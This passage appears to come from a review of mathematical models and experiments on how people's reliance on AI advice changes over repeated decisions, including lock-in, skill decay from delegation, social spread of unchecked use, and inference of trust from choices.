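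For the reward-only rule, these conditions aren't enough to prevent lock-in. Lamberton and colleagues consider steps of C/(n + C) and prove that reliance is certain to end at the better option only if C is at most 1 divided by the accuracy of the worse option. If the worse option is a doctor who is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 1.43. A step of 1/(n + 1) is safe whatever the accuracies, but reliance can then take very long to settle. *How fast is the bandit?*, a later analysis of the same rule, shows that with this step the distance from full reliance eventually shrinks like n raised to the power of minus the accuracy gap. For a gap of 0.1, halving the distance takes 1,024 times as many cases. A doctor won't see enough cases for reliance to settle, so the guarantee has little practical use when the two accuracies are close.

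Lamberton and Pagès found that shrinking the penalty toward zero largely removes this difficulty. If the step size and the penalty both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, the distance from full reliance shrinks at that rate too, whatever the size of the gap. Halving that distance then takes four times as many cases.

Shrinking steps also depend on the AI staying the same. Suppose the hospital replaces the AI after 1,000 lesions, and the new one has an error variance of 4 instead of 1, equal to the doctor's own. The best weight drops from 0.8 to 0.5. A doctor who corrects her weight with a constant step of 0.01 covers half of that drop, on average, in about eight cases. A doctor whose step has been shrinking as 1/(5n) needs about 540 cases, because a thousand measurements of the old AI still count in her weight. Constant steps let the weight follow a changing AI,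 but they also keep it fluctuating when the AI stays the same, which makes them inefficient in that case.

The reward-only rule adapts poorly to changes in the AI's accuracy, whatever the step size. Suppose a doctor has reached 99% reliance on an AI that was right 80% of the time, and an update cuts its accuracy to 60%. With a step size of 0.1, the bound of Lamberton and colleagues implies at least an 84% chance that she never again decides a case alone. The AI is still right more often than not, and each success increases her reliance, while the additional errors don't reduce it. Under the rule that gives errors and successes equal weight, her average reliance would move halfway to its new long-run level in about ten cases.

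### Why noise matters at unstable points

Mathematicians study all these rules as examples of stochastic approximation, a process in which a quantity moves by small steps. Each step combines a predictable part, called the drift, with a random part that averages zero. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the random parts largely cancel out over long stretches, and the quantity comes to follow the path it would take under the drift alone. We can then look for possible end points among the levels where the drift is zero.

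Whether the process can end at such a level depends on whether the level is stable. Benaïm (1999) proved that the process has a positive probability of converging to a stable level as long as it can keep reaching that level's basin of attraction, according to *Phase transitions in non-linear urns with interacting types* (2020). *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010) restates a theorem of Pemantle (1990) for unstable levels: if the drift near a level points away from it, and the random part doesn't fade out there, the probability of converging to that level is zero. The randomness keeps knocking the process off the level, and the drift then carries it further away.

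An example with an unstable level is a doctor who goes by habit. For each patient she recalls three of her past cases at random, and uses the AI if she used it in at least two of them. If x is the share of past cases in which she used it, she uses it now with probability 3x² − 2x³. The drift has the sign of

3x² − 2x³ − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. At 50% she is as likely to use the AI as not, so chance keeps disturbing her, and Pemantle's theorem rules out a lasting balance. She must end at full or zero reliance. The accuracy of the AI doesn't appear in the formula at all.

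The theorem concerns an unlimited number of cases, so a doctor's reliance can still appear settled at an unstable level for a whole career. In this example, each new case changes x by at most 1/n, and a doctor who was at exactly 50% after 1,000 cases would typically need tens of thousands more to move ten percentage points away.

When the AI is better, zero is an unstable level of reliance for the doctor who rewards successes only, but Pemantle's result doesn't rule out her reliance settling there. The randomness in her rule comes from the choice between using the AI and deciding alone, and near zero she almost always decides alone. The noise that would move her reliance away from zero therefore fades as she gets close to it. Lamberton and colleagues call this a noiseless trap, and it is why they needed new methods. If errors count too, her own mistakes keep pushing reliance away from zero.

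### Memory and thresholds

Many people look back over recent experience and judge whether it has been good enough, rather than gradually adjusting a probability. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) simulate a rule of this kind in *When Should AI Follow?*. They study how a person and an AI should divide a chain of yes-or-no steps, such as the stages of a financial analysis, so their findings apply to reliance on advice only by analogy.

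Each step in the chain scores 1 if it comes out well and 0 if it comes out badly. The next step scores 1 if a weighted average of the last K scores is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A stylised AI weights all K scores equally, while a stylised person gives the most recent score K times the weight of the oldest. If the last five scores, oldest first, are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the equal-weight average is 0.6 and the next step comes out well. With the recency weighting, the average is 6/15, or 0.4, and the next step comes out badly.

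Sen and Jakkaraju report that chains fall into "absorbing regimes" of success or failure. An agent that weights past outcomes equally stays in the regime it inherits, so the best joint results came when a person who had done well went first and an equal-weight agent took over. After a bad start, an agent that ignored the past and chose at random did better than an equal-weight agent because it could leave the failure regime. They describe recency weighting as a compromise that leaves a bad regime more easily but also drops out of a good one.

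Their equations don't support this last claim for an agent that works alone. Only the first K scores are random. After that, a new 1 never lowers either kind of average and a new 0 never raises it, so under both kinds of memory the chain repeats the first score after those K forever. The weights only determine which regime the chain enters.

Memory has the effect that Sen and Jakkaraju describe if new outcomes keep arriving. Suppose the doctor sees the AI's answer and the truth in every case, and follows the AI whenever its average accuracy over the last five cases is at least 0.5. An AI that is right 80% of the time falls below that threshold 6% of the time if she weights the cases equally and 9% of the time if she uses recency weights. With recency weights, she stops following the AI after two errors in a row, while with equal weights she stops after three errors in five cases. Recency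 weights therefore let her notice a deterioration sooner but make her reject a good AI more often. If she saw the AI's results only when she used it, then with either kind of memory she would stop using it permanently the first time it fell below the threshold, because she would see no new results that could raise its average.

### Inertia in reliance on automation

Researchers in human factors, who study how people operate technical systems, modelled how people rely on automation over repeated decisions long before the current generation of AI. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes an operator who supervises a plant and can run it automatically or by hand.

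The operator holds a belief about the automation's capability. When information is available, this belief moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the true capability. Her trust then moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the belief, with some random variation. Her self-confidence follows her belief about her own capability in the same way. Trust and self-confidence shape her preference for automatic over manual control. She switches to automatic control when the preference rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when it falls below −θ.

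Each adjustment corrects a constant fraction of the error, like the doctor's correction of her weight, and so delays the effect of a fault. The two thresholds add to this delay. In a simplified example with a single adjustment, the automation has been better than the operator by 0.2 and suddenly becomes worse by 0.2. Her preference moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward the new difference in each period, and θ is 0.1. She starts to prefer manual control in the 7th period but doesn't switch the automation off until the 14th. If the automation then recovered, she would be equally slow to switch it back on.

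The thresholds also make the operator's behaviour more extreme than her preference, because her preference settles at an intermediate value but she must run the plant in either automatic or manual mode. If the two capabilities differ by less than θ, her preference settles between the thresholds and she tends to keep the mode she was already using. Two operators with the same trust, skill and machine can then behave in opposite ways because of what happened to them earlier.

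Gao and Lee report that their simulations reproduce the inertia of trust and its nonlinear relation to reliance, both found in earlier experiments. In their model, when information is available, the operator's belief moves towards the automation's true capability rather than towards the latest success or failure. The model therefore leaves out a source of error that matters in the other rules, where an unlucky run of outcomes can mislead the operator.

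The model distinguishes between two kinds of automation. An air traffic controller can watch how the radar performs even when she isn't relying on it, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. For automation of the second kind, Gao and Lee assume that after an operator switches to manual control, her belief drifts back towards her initial opinion. The doctor who gave up on a separate program after a few failures kept her low estimate permanently, whereas this operator gradually forgets. If she was optimistic at the start, she will eventually try the automation again, so she can correct a mistaken rejection. But if the automation really is much worse than she is, she may use it, find out that it is poor, return to manual control, forget and start again, so her reliance never settles. If she was pessimistic enough at the start, her pessimism returns while she works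 manually, and even if the automation is good, she never finds out unless chance pushes her preference over the threshold.

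## When reliance changes the user's skill or other users' behaviour

The models so far assumed that the doctor was right in 70% of cases however much she used the AI. But a doctor who hands most of her cases to the AI gets less practice and may get worse at the ones she keeps. The AI then looks better by comparison, so she hands over more. Her colleagues may also copy her reliance, and a developer whose customers never check its product has less reason to make it safe. When reliance changes the quantities it responds to, such as the doctor's own accuracy, two people who start out nearly alike can end up relying on AI to very different degrees.

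### Skill and delegation together

Huang and Vishnoi describe a user by two numbers that change over time. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and her average loss on a task she does alone is (1 − θ)². Her delegation, p, is the share of tasks she hands to an AI whose skill, θ_a, is fixed. If we treat the loss as the error rate, the doctor who is wrong in 30% of cases has a skill of 1 − √0.3, or about 0.45, and the AI that is wrong in 20% has a skill of about 0.55.

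The two numbers change at these rates:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the equation for skill, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents the effect of practice, which is larger when she does more tasks herself and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents the effect of disuse, which grows with the share of tasks she delegates and how much skill she has, and the constant Δ sets the strength of this decay. In the equation for delegation, the square bracket is her loss minus the AI's, so her delegation rises while the AI does better and falls while she does better. The constant κ sets how fast she adjusts. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep both numbers between 0 and 1.

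Suppose a hospital rule fixes the share of cases that she delegates. Her skill then settles where practice and disuse balance, at

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp).

With a decay strength of 2, her skill settles at 0.6 if she delegates a quarter of her cases and at 0.33 if she delegates half. Each share of cases she delegates leads to a single stable skill level, regardless of her initial skill.

If she is free to adjust, delegation can stay constant at an intermediate level only when her skill equals the AI's. Her skill must also be constant, which requires

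p = (1 − θ_a) / (1 − θ_a + Δθ_a).

With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, the balance is at a user skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third, but it is unstable. If the user's skill slips slightly below 0.5, the AI does better than she does and she delegates more, which lowers her skill further. If her skill rises slightly above 0.5, she delegates less and improves. The only stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

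Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. They show that skill and delegation can't cycle forever, so every path ends at a point where both are constant. They also show that starting with less skill or more delegation never leads to more skill later. Each initial skill level therefore has one threshold for initial delegation, and a user who starts above it ends with no skill. The boundary passes through the unstable balance, and a user who starts exactly on the boundary ends at that balance.

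Solving the equations numerically, with a decay strength of 2 and κ = 3, gives the following thresholds.

| Initial skill | Threshold if AI skill is 0.5 | Threshold if AI skill is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | under 1% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 11% |

With the weaker AI, a user whose initial skill is 0.4 becomes fully skilled if she starts by delegating 20% of her tasks, but loses all her skill if she starts at 30%. Even a user with an initial skill of 0.8, who starts out better than this AI, loses her skill if she starts by delegating 70%, because her skill falls below the AI's before she has cut back enough.

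A better AI lowers the thresholds because the user has to become more skilled before she starts to delegate less. Until then, she delegates more and practises less. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the threshold never rises as the AI improves, and that it approaches zero as the AI approaches perfection. Stronger decay also lowers it. Faster adjustment lowers it for users less skilled than the AI, but not for more skilled users, because they stop delegating sooner.

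### Early gains and later losses

A user with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.327 at first, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. Without the AI, however, practice would raise her skill past the AI's and eventually to 1, where her loss would be zero. She instead ends up delegating every task, at a loss of 0.25.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that users who start out less skilled than the AI always reach a point where they do worse with it than they would have without it. This happens no later than when they would have overtaken the AI through unaided practice. A user with a skill of 0.4 needs 0.74 units of the model's time to overtake an AI with a skill of 0.5, but 10.9 units to overtake one with a skill of 0.9. So the better the AI is, the longer a trial may have to run before it shows any harm. Users below the boundary eventually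 reach full skill, but they lag behind those who never had the AI.

These losses depend on the assumption that practice alone makes everyone perfect. If the doctor's skill could never exceed 0.45, she would never overtake an AI with a skill of 0.55. Full delegation would then be the only stable outcome, and her patients would do better than if she relied on her own judgement. The warning about long-run losses therefore applies to tasks at which experienced people can outperform the AI.

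Huang and Vishnoi also study three ways of moving the boundary. In the first, users react more strongly when they outperform the AI than when it outperforms them. More starting points then lead to full skill, but only people who start out more skilled than the AI can benefit, because nothing changes for the others while the AI is ahead.

The second is to add a term λ to the AI's loss when users compare it with their own, to reflect the value of staying in practice. A λ of 0.11 makes an AI with a skill of 0.5 seem like one with a skill of 0.4. For a user whose own skill is 0.4, this raises the threshold from 24% to 43%. The third, a penalty for AI-generated work that a teacher detects, also makes the AI less attractive. The effects of all three are derived from the model, and nobody has yet tested them on users.

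### Whether skill decays this way

Huang and Vishnoi cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better with AI but remembered less or performed worse once they no longer had it. These studies support the general idea that delegation reduces later skill. They are weaker evidence for the decay term, because people who delegate may learn less than others without losing anything they already knew.

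If we set Δ to zero in the model, skill never falls. A user who starts below the AI's skill may still increase her delegation so fast that she stops practising before she catches up. Her skill then stays where it is, and she ends up delegating everything. A user who starts with more skill or less delegation overtakes the AI and reaches full skill. The outcome still depends on the starting point, but with Δ at zero, delegating too much leaves people at an intermediate skill. To find out whether skill decays, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before and after a period of delegation.

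The model also lets skill decay to zero, although a doctor who stopped reading scans would presumably remember something. In the general version, skill falls towards a floor. If the floor is 0.2 and the user and the AI both have skill 0.5, the user can start by delegating up to 45% of her tasks without losing her skill, compared with 33% when skill can fall to zero. The speed of the decline is also an assumption, set partly by the factor θ(1 − θ), which makes skill fall very slowly when it is close to 1. Huang and Vishnoi describe this factor as a mathematical choice, not a claim about how people learn.

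A doctor who always reaches a judgement before looking at the AI's advice may not fit the model. She can follow the AI in every disagreement and still practise her own judgement on every patient. The decay term applies to people who hand the task over to the AI, so we can't simply substitute the reliance rate for p.

None of the parameters has been measured. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate them, but their only estimates, a decay strength of 2.38 and an adjustment speed of 4.59, come from four periods of invented data. In real data, if users choose which tasks to do alone, their results on those tasks may not reflect their skill on the rest, so the researchers recommend giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI.

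The equation for delegation also makes the strong assumption that users adjust to the true average difference between their own loss and the AI's, even if they almost never use the AI. The model therefore leaves out learning from selective feedback, which could make a user give up a good AI before her skill had time to change.

### Whether the middle point can be stable

Huang and Vishnoi vary many of their assumptions and find two stable outcomes each time. An AI whose performance varies between tasks has the same effect as a steady one with the same average loss. If users overestimate the AI, more starting points lead to low skill. Random errors in how users compare themselves with the AI blur the boundary between starting points that lead to low skill and those that don't, but they don't remove it. If users also learn from the AI's answers, the worse outcome improves. In one example, it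 reaches a skill of only 0.17 when the AI's skill is 0.5, the decay strength is 2 and learning is half as strong as decay. Some of these results are exact, and others come from simulations.

Their variants all keep the two effects that make the middle point unstable: more delegation lowers skill, and lower skill leads to more delegation. In the equations, nothing opposes the second effect at the middle point, because the level of delegation there doesn't directly affect whether delegation rises or falls. The middle point could be stable if a user as good as the AI learned more by delegating than by practising, or if more delegation directly slowed its own growth.

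The rule that punishes errors as much as it rewards successes has this second property, because a user who delegates more sees more of the AI's errors. We can combine it with Huang and Vishnoi's equation for skill by replacing their equation for delegation with

rate of change of p = κ[(1 − θ)²(1 − p) − (1 − θ_a)²p].

When the AI's skill is 0.5 and the decay strength is 2, the user's full skill without delegation is still stable, but the other stable outcome is now a user skill of 0.15 with 74% delegation. Because the AI makes errors, the user keeps doing some tasks herself and never stops practising completely. Reliance can therefore settle at an intermediate level when skill decays, although in this example the user is left with little skill.

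### Checking the AI's answer

Users can also have the AI do a task and then check the result. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) suggests that people who care most about output will settle into accepting answers with little checking. Hila describes this path but does not derive it from a solved model.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who can each solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or check it. They tend to choose the option with the highest expected score after subtracting the effort involved. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the doctor catches half of its errors and then solves 70% of those cases herself. Checking raises her expected accuracy from 80% to

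80% + 20% × 0.5 × 0.7 = 87%,

so it is worthwhile if the effort costs her less than seven percentage points of accuracy.

In the simulations, checking an answer also showed people whether it was correct, partly correct or wrong. Using an answer without checking it gave them a weaker signal that made the AI look better than it was. People who learned about a poor AI by checking therefore ended up with a lower opinion of it.

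Biswas then models people who learn from each other. If two doctors think the AI is right 60% and 90% of the time, and each moves a third of the way towards the other's estimate, they end up at 70% and 80%, and their average stays at 75%. Biswas proves that such averaging brings opinions closer together without changing their mean, provided that everyone gives and receives the same total influence. In simulations where people learned from their neighbours' experiences, who was connected to whom made almost no difference to how many errors they accepted unchecked.

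The result changes if well-connected people share opinions that differ systematically from other people's. When the best-connected people started out sceptical, average trust fell from 0.53 to 0.46, and the measure of unchecked errors fell from 0.30 to 0.27. That measure counts a wrong answer as 1 and a partly correct one as a half, averaged over all tasks. Biswas calls it overreliance, using the term in its cruder sense, which covers any acceptance of wrong advice.

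### When unchecked use spreads

People may also copy what their colleagues do, regardless of what they believe about the AI. Biswas represents this by adding sπ to the value of accepting an answer unchecked, where π is the share of a person's neighbours who did so in the last round and s is the strength of their influence. With a poor AI and hard tasks, when s was raised from 0 to 0.6, the share of answers people checked fell from 29% to 0.2%. The measure of unchecked errors rose from 0.30 to 0.52, although neither the AI nor people's abilities had changed.

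A simplified version shows when a group could have two stable outcomes. Let u be the share of people who accept answers unchecked, c the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts unchecked answers, and k how consistently people choose the better option. The group is in balance when

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(su − c))).

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in u with a maximum slope of ks/4. It can cross the straight line u three times only if that slope exceeds 1, so ks must be greater than 4. The advantage c must also lie within a certain range, which is about 0.26 to 0.34 when k = 10 and s = 0.6. With those values and c = 0.3, the group settles at 7% unchecked use if it starts below 50% and at 93% if it starts above.

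In the full simulations, however, groups that started with high or low trust ended at the same level for every strength of influence, even when people chose much more consistently. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, random variation and changes in the advantage of being careful. The simulations therefore predict that checking will decline gradually as social influence grows, not that identical groups will end up at opposite extremes.

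Biswas also tests remedies, starting from a group that checks only 4% of answers. Checking became nearly universal when people could see others checking and were influenced by it. Reducing the influence of unchecked use to 60% of its original strength raised checking to 17%, and making checking a quarter as burdensome raised it to 12%. The comparison is biased towards visible checking, because Biswas set its influence at 1.0 and that of unchecked use at only 0.3. When visible checking had less influence, checking recovered only partially.

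Biswas didn't fit the model to data, so nobody knows how strong this influence is among real users. The simulations also assume that users' skill at solving tasks and spotting errors stays fixed. If people lose these skills when they stop checking, a group may find it harder to start checking again than in the simulations.

### When developers respond to checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models how the AI itself changes in response to users. The paper treats trust as a willingness to check less often. Each user deals with one developer for ten rounds. The developer makes either a safe product, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which brings a penalty when someone uses it.

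Some users always use the product without checking it, and others never use it. A third group checks in every round and stops using the product if it was unsafe in the previous one. Two other types start by checking every round. One starts checking only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, and the other does so after three unsafe ones. Users gradually copy other users whose strategies earn more, and developers do the same with other developers.

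Bashir and colleagues identify three stable long-run regimes.

| Regime | Stable if |
|---|---|
| Products are unsafe and nobody uses them | unsafe products harm users |
| Products are unsafe and everyone uses them unchecked | unsafe products still benefit users, and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety |
| Products are safe and everyone uses them unchecked | the penalty is higher than the cost of safety |

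If unsafe products are harmful and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, two of these three regimes are stable, and the starting point determines which one develops. Users don't check products in any of the three. Once all products are safe, checking has a cost but never finds a problem, so users who don't check do better. A high enough penalty keeps developers making safe products even when nobody checks, but with a lower penalty, this depends on users continuing to check.

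Only a few users may need to check for safety to be profitable. In the numerical examples, which use illustrative values rather than estimates, each round of use is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but a user who checks every round leaves after the first, so the developer averages only 0.39 over ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from either user. Safety is therefore more profitable if more than about 11% of users check, but each user would prefer that others do the checking.

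Whether anyone checks depends on how much each check reduces the user's payoff. In these examples, an unsafe product reduces that payoff by 0.8 per round, and checking every round prevents an average of 0.72 of this loss. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.1, checking is worthwhile when more than 14% of developers are unsafe. At 0.5, the threshold rises to 69%, and above 0.72 checking is never worthwhile.

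For costs below 0.72, these payoffs imply a possible balance in which about 11% of users check every round, the rest never check, and some developers are unsafe. Bashir and colleagues exclude this balance from their list of possible ones, but their reason applies only when unsafe products still benefit users. If these are the only two kinds of user, the process does not settle at this balance. Users stop checking when products are safe, developers then cut back on safety, and users start checking again.

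The simulations show a similar pattern with all five types of user. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers turned to unsafe products, and users then abandoned them. When the checking cost was low, nearly all developers stayed safe and many users remained cautious. Even that may be temporary, because the penalty was lower than the cost of safety, so safe products would not last without checking. Users gain very little by not checking when the cost is low, so checking could be declining too slowly to see.

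Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn from their own results and occasionally try a strategy at random. With random trials 1% of the time, developers turned to unsafe products once a check reduced a user's payoff by 2. With random trials 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe with the same reduction. Random trials keep some users checking even when it leaves them worse off, which protects the majority who never check.

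## Experiments in which people learn whether the AI was right

The simplest way to test the models is to tell participants the right answer after every decision, whether or not they followed the AI. Nobody then gets stuck at zero reliance for lack of evidence. If all tasks look alike, people who learn by Bayes' rule should move towards full or zero reliance, depending on whether the AI is more accurate than they are. People who react equally to successes and errors should drift towards a level in between. In most of these experiments, each participant makes only 10 to 30 decisions with the same AI on the same task.

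### Whether a belief moves at all

In *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026), Biswas and colleagues examine separately whether people change their opinion of an AI after seeing it succeed or fail, and how much they change it when they do. The data come from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), an experiment with 240 American adults. Each participant completed ten trials each of checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. A scripted AI was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. Participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one even on trials where they had chosen to answer themselves, and then rated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

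Before each task, participants also said what they would believe after one correct answer from the AI, and after one wrong answer. These replies show how firm the starting belief is. Someone who starts at 60%, and would go up to 64% or down to 54%, holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on nine earlier cases. Bayes' rule then determines how far each outcome should shift the belief. In the original analysis, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as their own forecasts implied (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be exact).

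In the reanalysis, the stated belief didn't change on about two thirds of trials. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at the trials on which it did, the slope was 0.95, close to the full Bayesian step. The "half as far" average therefore combines many trials with no visible change and fewer with a change of roughly the right size.

This doesn't prove that people switch between ignoring evidence and using it properly. A participant's belief could rise steadily, by four points after every success, while she moves the slider only once the change has built up to at least ten points. Her reports would then stay the same after some successes and jump after others. The authors therefore treat the 0.95 as a description of the reports that moved, not as a rate of learning.

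Participants were more likely to change their stated belief about the AI when its result surprised them. If a participant was 90% sure the AI would be right, the estimated odds that she would change her stated belief were almost three times as high after an error as after a success. When participants with the same starting belief did change it, their new beliefs were about 19 points higher after a success than after an error. A rule that always moves belief 19% of the way toward the outcome would produce the same difference. Under that rule, an error would also lower belief more in someone who had expected the AI to succeed.

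*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) also gives expectations a central role. Online participants tried to detect deepfakes with advice from an AI, which they received either while deciding or after making an initial judgement. The advice improved their detection equally in both conditions. In the researchers' computational model, participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on their changing trust in it, which was based on how capable they expected it to be.

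If beliefs were converging, people should change them less and less as evidence accumulates. In the three-task experiment, participants changed their stated belief on about 37% of the first three trials and on 29% to 33% of later ones. The decline was small, and most stated beliefs stayed the same even after the first outcome.

The errors in people's beliefs suggest that they should have adjusted them further. Participants who changed their belief at least once started a task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and finished it 21 points away. A Bayesian who gave their starting belief the weight of ten cases would have halved the error, to 15 points, in ten trials. Participants who never moved the belief slider in 30 trials stayed about 30 points away, even though the outcomes they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's.

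Participants changed their stated belief about as often after answering themselves (33% of trials) as after letting the AI answer (30%). They evidently kept track of whether advice they hadn't used was right, so models in which people learn only from the advice they follow don't describe them.

Biswas and colleagues also tried to find out which rule each individual followed. They fitted 18 candidate rules to each sequence of ten beliefs that a participant reported in one task. A belief that never changed was the best fit for 233 of the 656 sequences (36%), and the next most common best fit was a rule that responds differently to successes and failures. They then simulated sequences from known rules and checked how often the same method identified the right one. It did so 60% of the time for the constant belief, 40% for the rule that responds differently to successes and failures, and no more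 than 16% for several other rules, so ten trials are too few to determine which rule an individual followed.

### How much of the past carries over

Participants believed they were working with the same AI in all three tasks, and they carried part of their opinion of it from one task to the next. A participant who finished a task with a belief ten points higher than another's started the next task about three points higher. Once participants' beliefs were taken into account, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no further difference.

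The original paper treats any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. A person who doesn't know how good an AI is in general can reasonably treat how well it handles grammar as some evidence of how well it plans trips, though that evidence was misleading in this experiment.

Only three tenths of the difference carries over to the next task, so the influence of the past on reliance fades here. Ten extra points after one task become three at the start of the next, and even without new evidence they would shrink to about one at the start of the task after that. In the models with several basins of attraction, by contrast, a small early difference can grow and decide the outcome.

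### From opinion to choice

The Bayesian doctor switches abruptly from her own judgement to the AI's once she expects it to be more accurate than she is. The choices in this experiment changed more gradually. Among equally self-confident participants, the odds of delegating were about seven times as high for those certain the AI would be right as for those certain it would be wrong. The odds were also almost five times as high for participants with no self-confidence as for those with full self-confidence, if they held the same belief about the AI. Individual participants could still have switched abruptly, because the average would also change gradually if each had a sharp threshold but the thresholds differed.

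Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured the reliance rate more directly. On each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Sixty people with degrees answered two-option school science questions and were right 67% of the time on their own. For half of them, the AI was right 71% of the time and its stated confidence was accurate. For the other half, it was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence. Twenty doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from lists of symptoms, choosing from four options. They were right 74% of the time on their own and used the AI that was right 71% of the time.

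Participants followed the AI more often in the next disagreement if they had just reported more trust in it. Across trust levels, the correlation between trust and the reliance rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

These correlations are high partly because the researchers pooled the disagreements of all participants at each trust level, which averages out most of the variation between single decisions. Pooling also makes it hard to tell whether each person follows the AI more when her trust rises, or whether trusting people follow it more than sceptical people throughout. The models of learning depend on the first explanation.

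In *The Influences of AI Locus of Causality and Trust in AI*, a study that followed people over time, Lee, Cho and Woo (2026) report that people's performance affected their trust in the AI, but their trust did not predict whether they later adopted its advice. The extent to which they saw the AI as the cause of what happened did predict later adoption. A change in trust may therefore not change reliance.

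The experiment with science questions can't show whether people move towards full or zero reliance, for two reasons. First, participants saw only 30 outcomes, and by the earlier calculation it would take about 800 to distinguish an adviser that is right 71% of the time from one that is right 67% of the time. Second, participants could use the AI's stated confidence to decide which advice to follow. Suppose a participant is right on 67% of questions however confident the AI is. With the accurately calibrated AI, she should follow the advice whenever the stated confidence is above 67%, which happens in about 58% of their disagreements. So an intermediate reliance rate could be the best one in this experiment.

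Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to correct for low and high trust. When a participant's trust fell below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer, which reduced the share of correct advice that participants rejected by 13% to 31%. When trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons its answer might be wrong, which reduced the share of wrong advice that they accepted by 10% to 23%.

If these effects lasted, an AI of this kind would raise low reliance and reduce high reliance, which could keep reliance at an intermediate level even where full reliance would be best. The researchers acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

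### Inferring trust from choices

Researchers can try to infer people's trust from their behavior instead of asking about it. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always at one of a few levels of trust that the researcher can't see. The level affects how likely the person is to accept advice, and it may change from one task to the next.

A version with two levels shows how the inference works. Suppose a person accepts 90% of recommendations when her trust is high and 40% when it is low. Between tasks, she has a 10% chance of moving to the other level. A researcher who considers both levels equally likely sees her reject a recommendation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her trust is high falls to

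0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 14%.

It may change before the next task, so the researcher adjusts this to

0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1 ≈ 21%.

If she accepts the next recommendation, the probability rises to 38%. One acceptance doesn't cancel one rejection, because people with low trust also accept quite often.

Researchers have to estimate these percentages from people's choices. A standard method starts with a guess, calculates how probable each level is at each task, and revises the percentages to fit. It repeats the last two steps until the percentages stop changing. Li and colleagues tried models with two to six levels and found that three gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. They let the chances of changing level and of accepting advice depend on the task, the stakes and the previous outcome.

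They fitted this model to the choices of the 245 online workers in their income-judging experiment. Workers at the highest level who accepted advice were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if it proved right rather than wrong. Workers at the lowest level who rejected advice were about 12 percentage points less likely to stay there if they learned that it had been right rather than wrong. So people who had overruled the AI could come to rely on it again, as one would expect when they see every outcome. When workers lost 20 points for a mistake instead of 5, they were between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay at the same level.

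One result is hard to interpret as learning about the AI. Workers at the lowest trust level who accepted advice were 19 percentage points more likely to stay at that level if the advice proved right than if it proved wrong. The researchers named the levels low, medium and high only after fitting the model, based on how often workers at each level accepted advice. Anything that makes a person accept more or less advice for several tasks in a row, such as tiredness or a change of strategy, could therefore appear as a level of "trust".

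The model's form also limits how it can represent long-run reliance. In the two-level example, the group ends up evenly divided between high and low trust wherever it starts, and the average acceptance rate settles at 65%. Individual users, however, keep moving between accepting 90% and 40% of recommendations. In the three-level version, the formula for the chance of leaving a level never gives exactly zero, so no user can stay at one level permanently. The model can therefore represent someone who has given up on the AI for good only as someone who is very slow to return.

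Later researchers have checked inferred trust against what people report. *When To Seek Help* did so with a similar model. Srinivasan and Thomason tested five simpler ways of estimating trust on 30 participants who had rated their trust. The best was a regression that predicted how trust changed after each interaction, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings. None was good at detecting when trust was especially low or high.

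In their comparison, reported trust had a correlation of 0.43 with a constant-step average, which gives recent successes and errors the most weight. It had a correlation of only 0.25 with the difference between the AI's accuracy and the participant's own over all previous problems, though that difference is what should guide reliance. This fits the idea that people learn by the simple rules better than the idea that they carefully track all past results. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because only the second measure included the participant's own accuracy.

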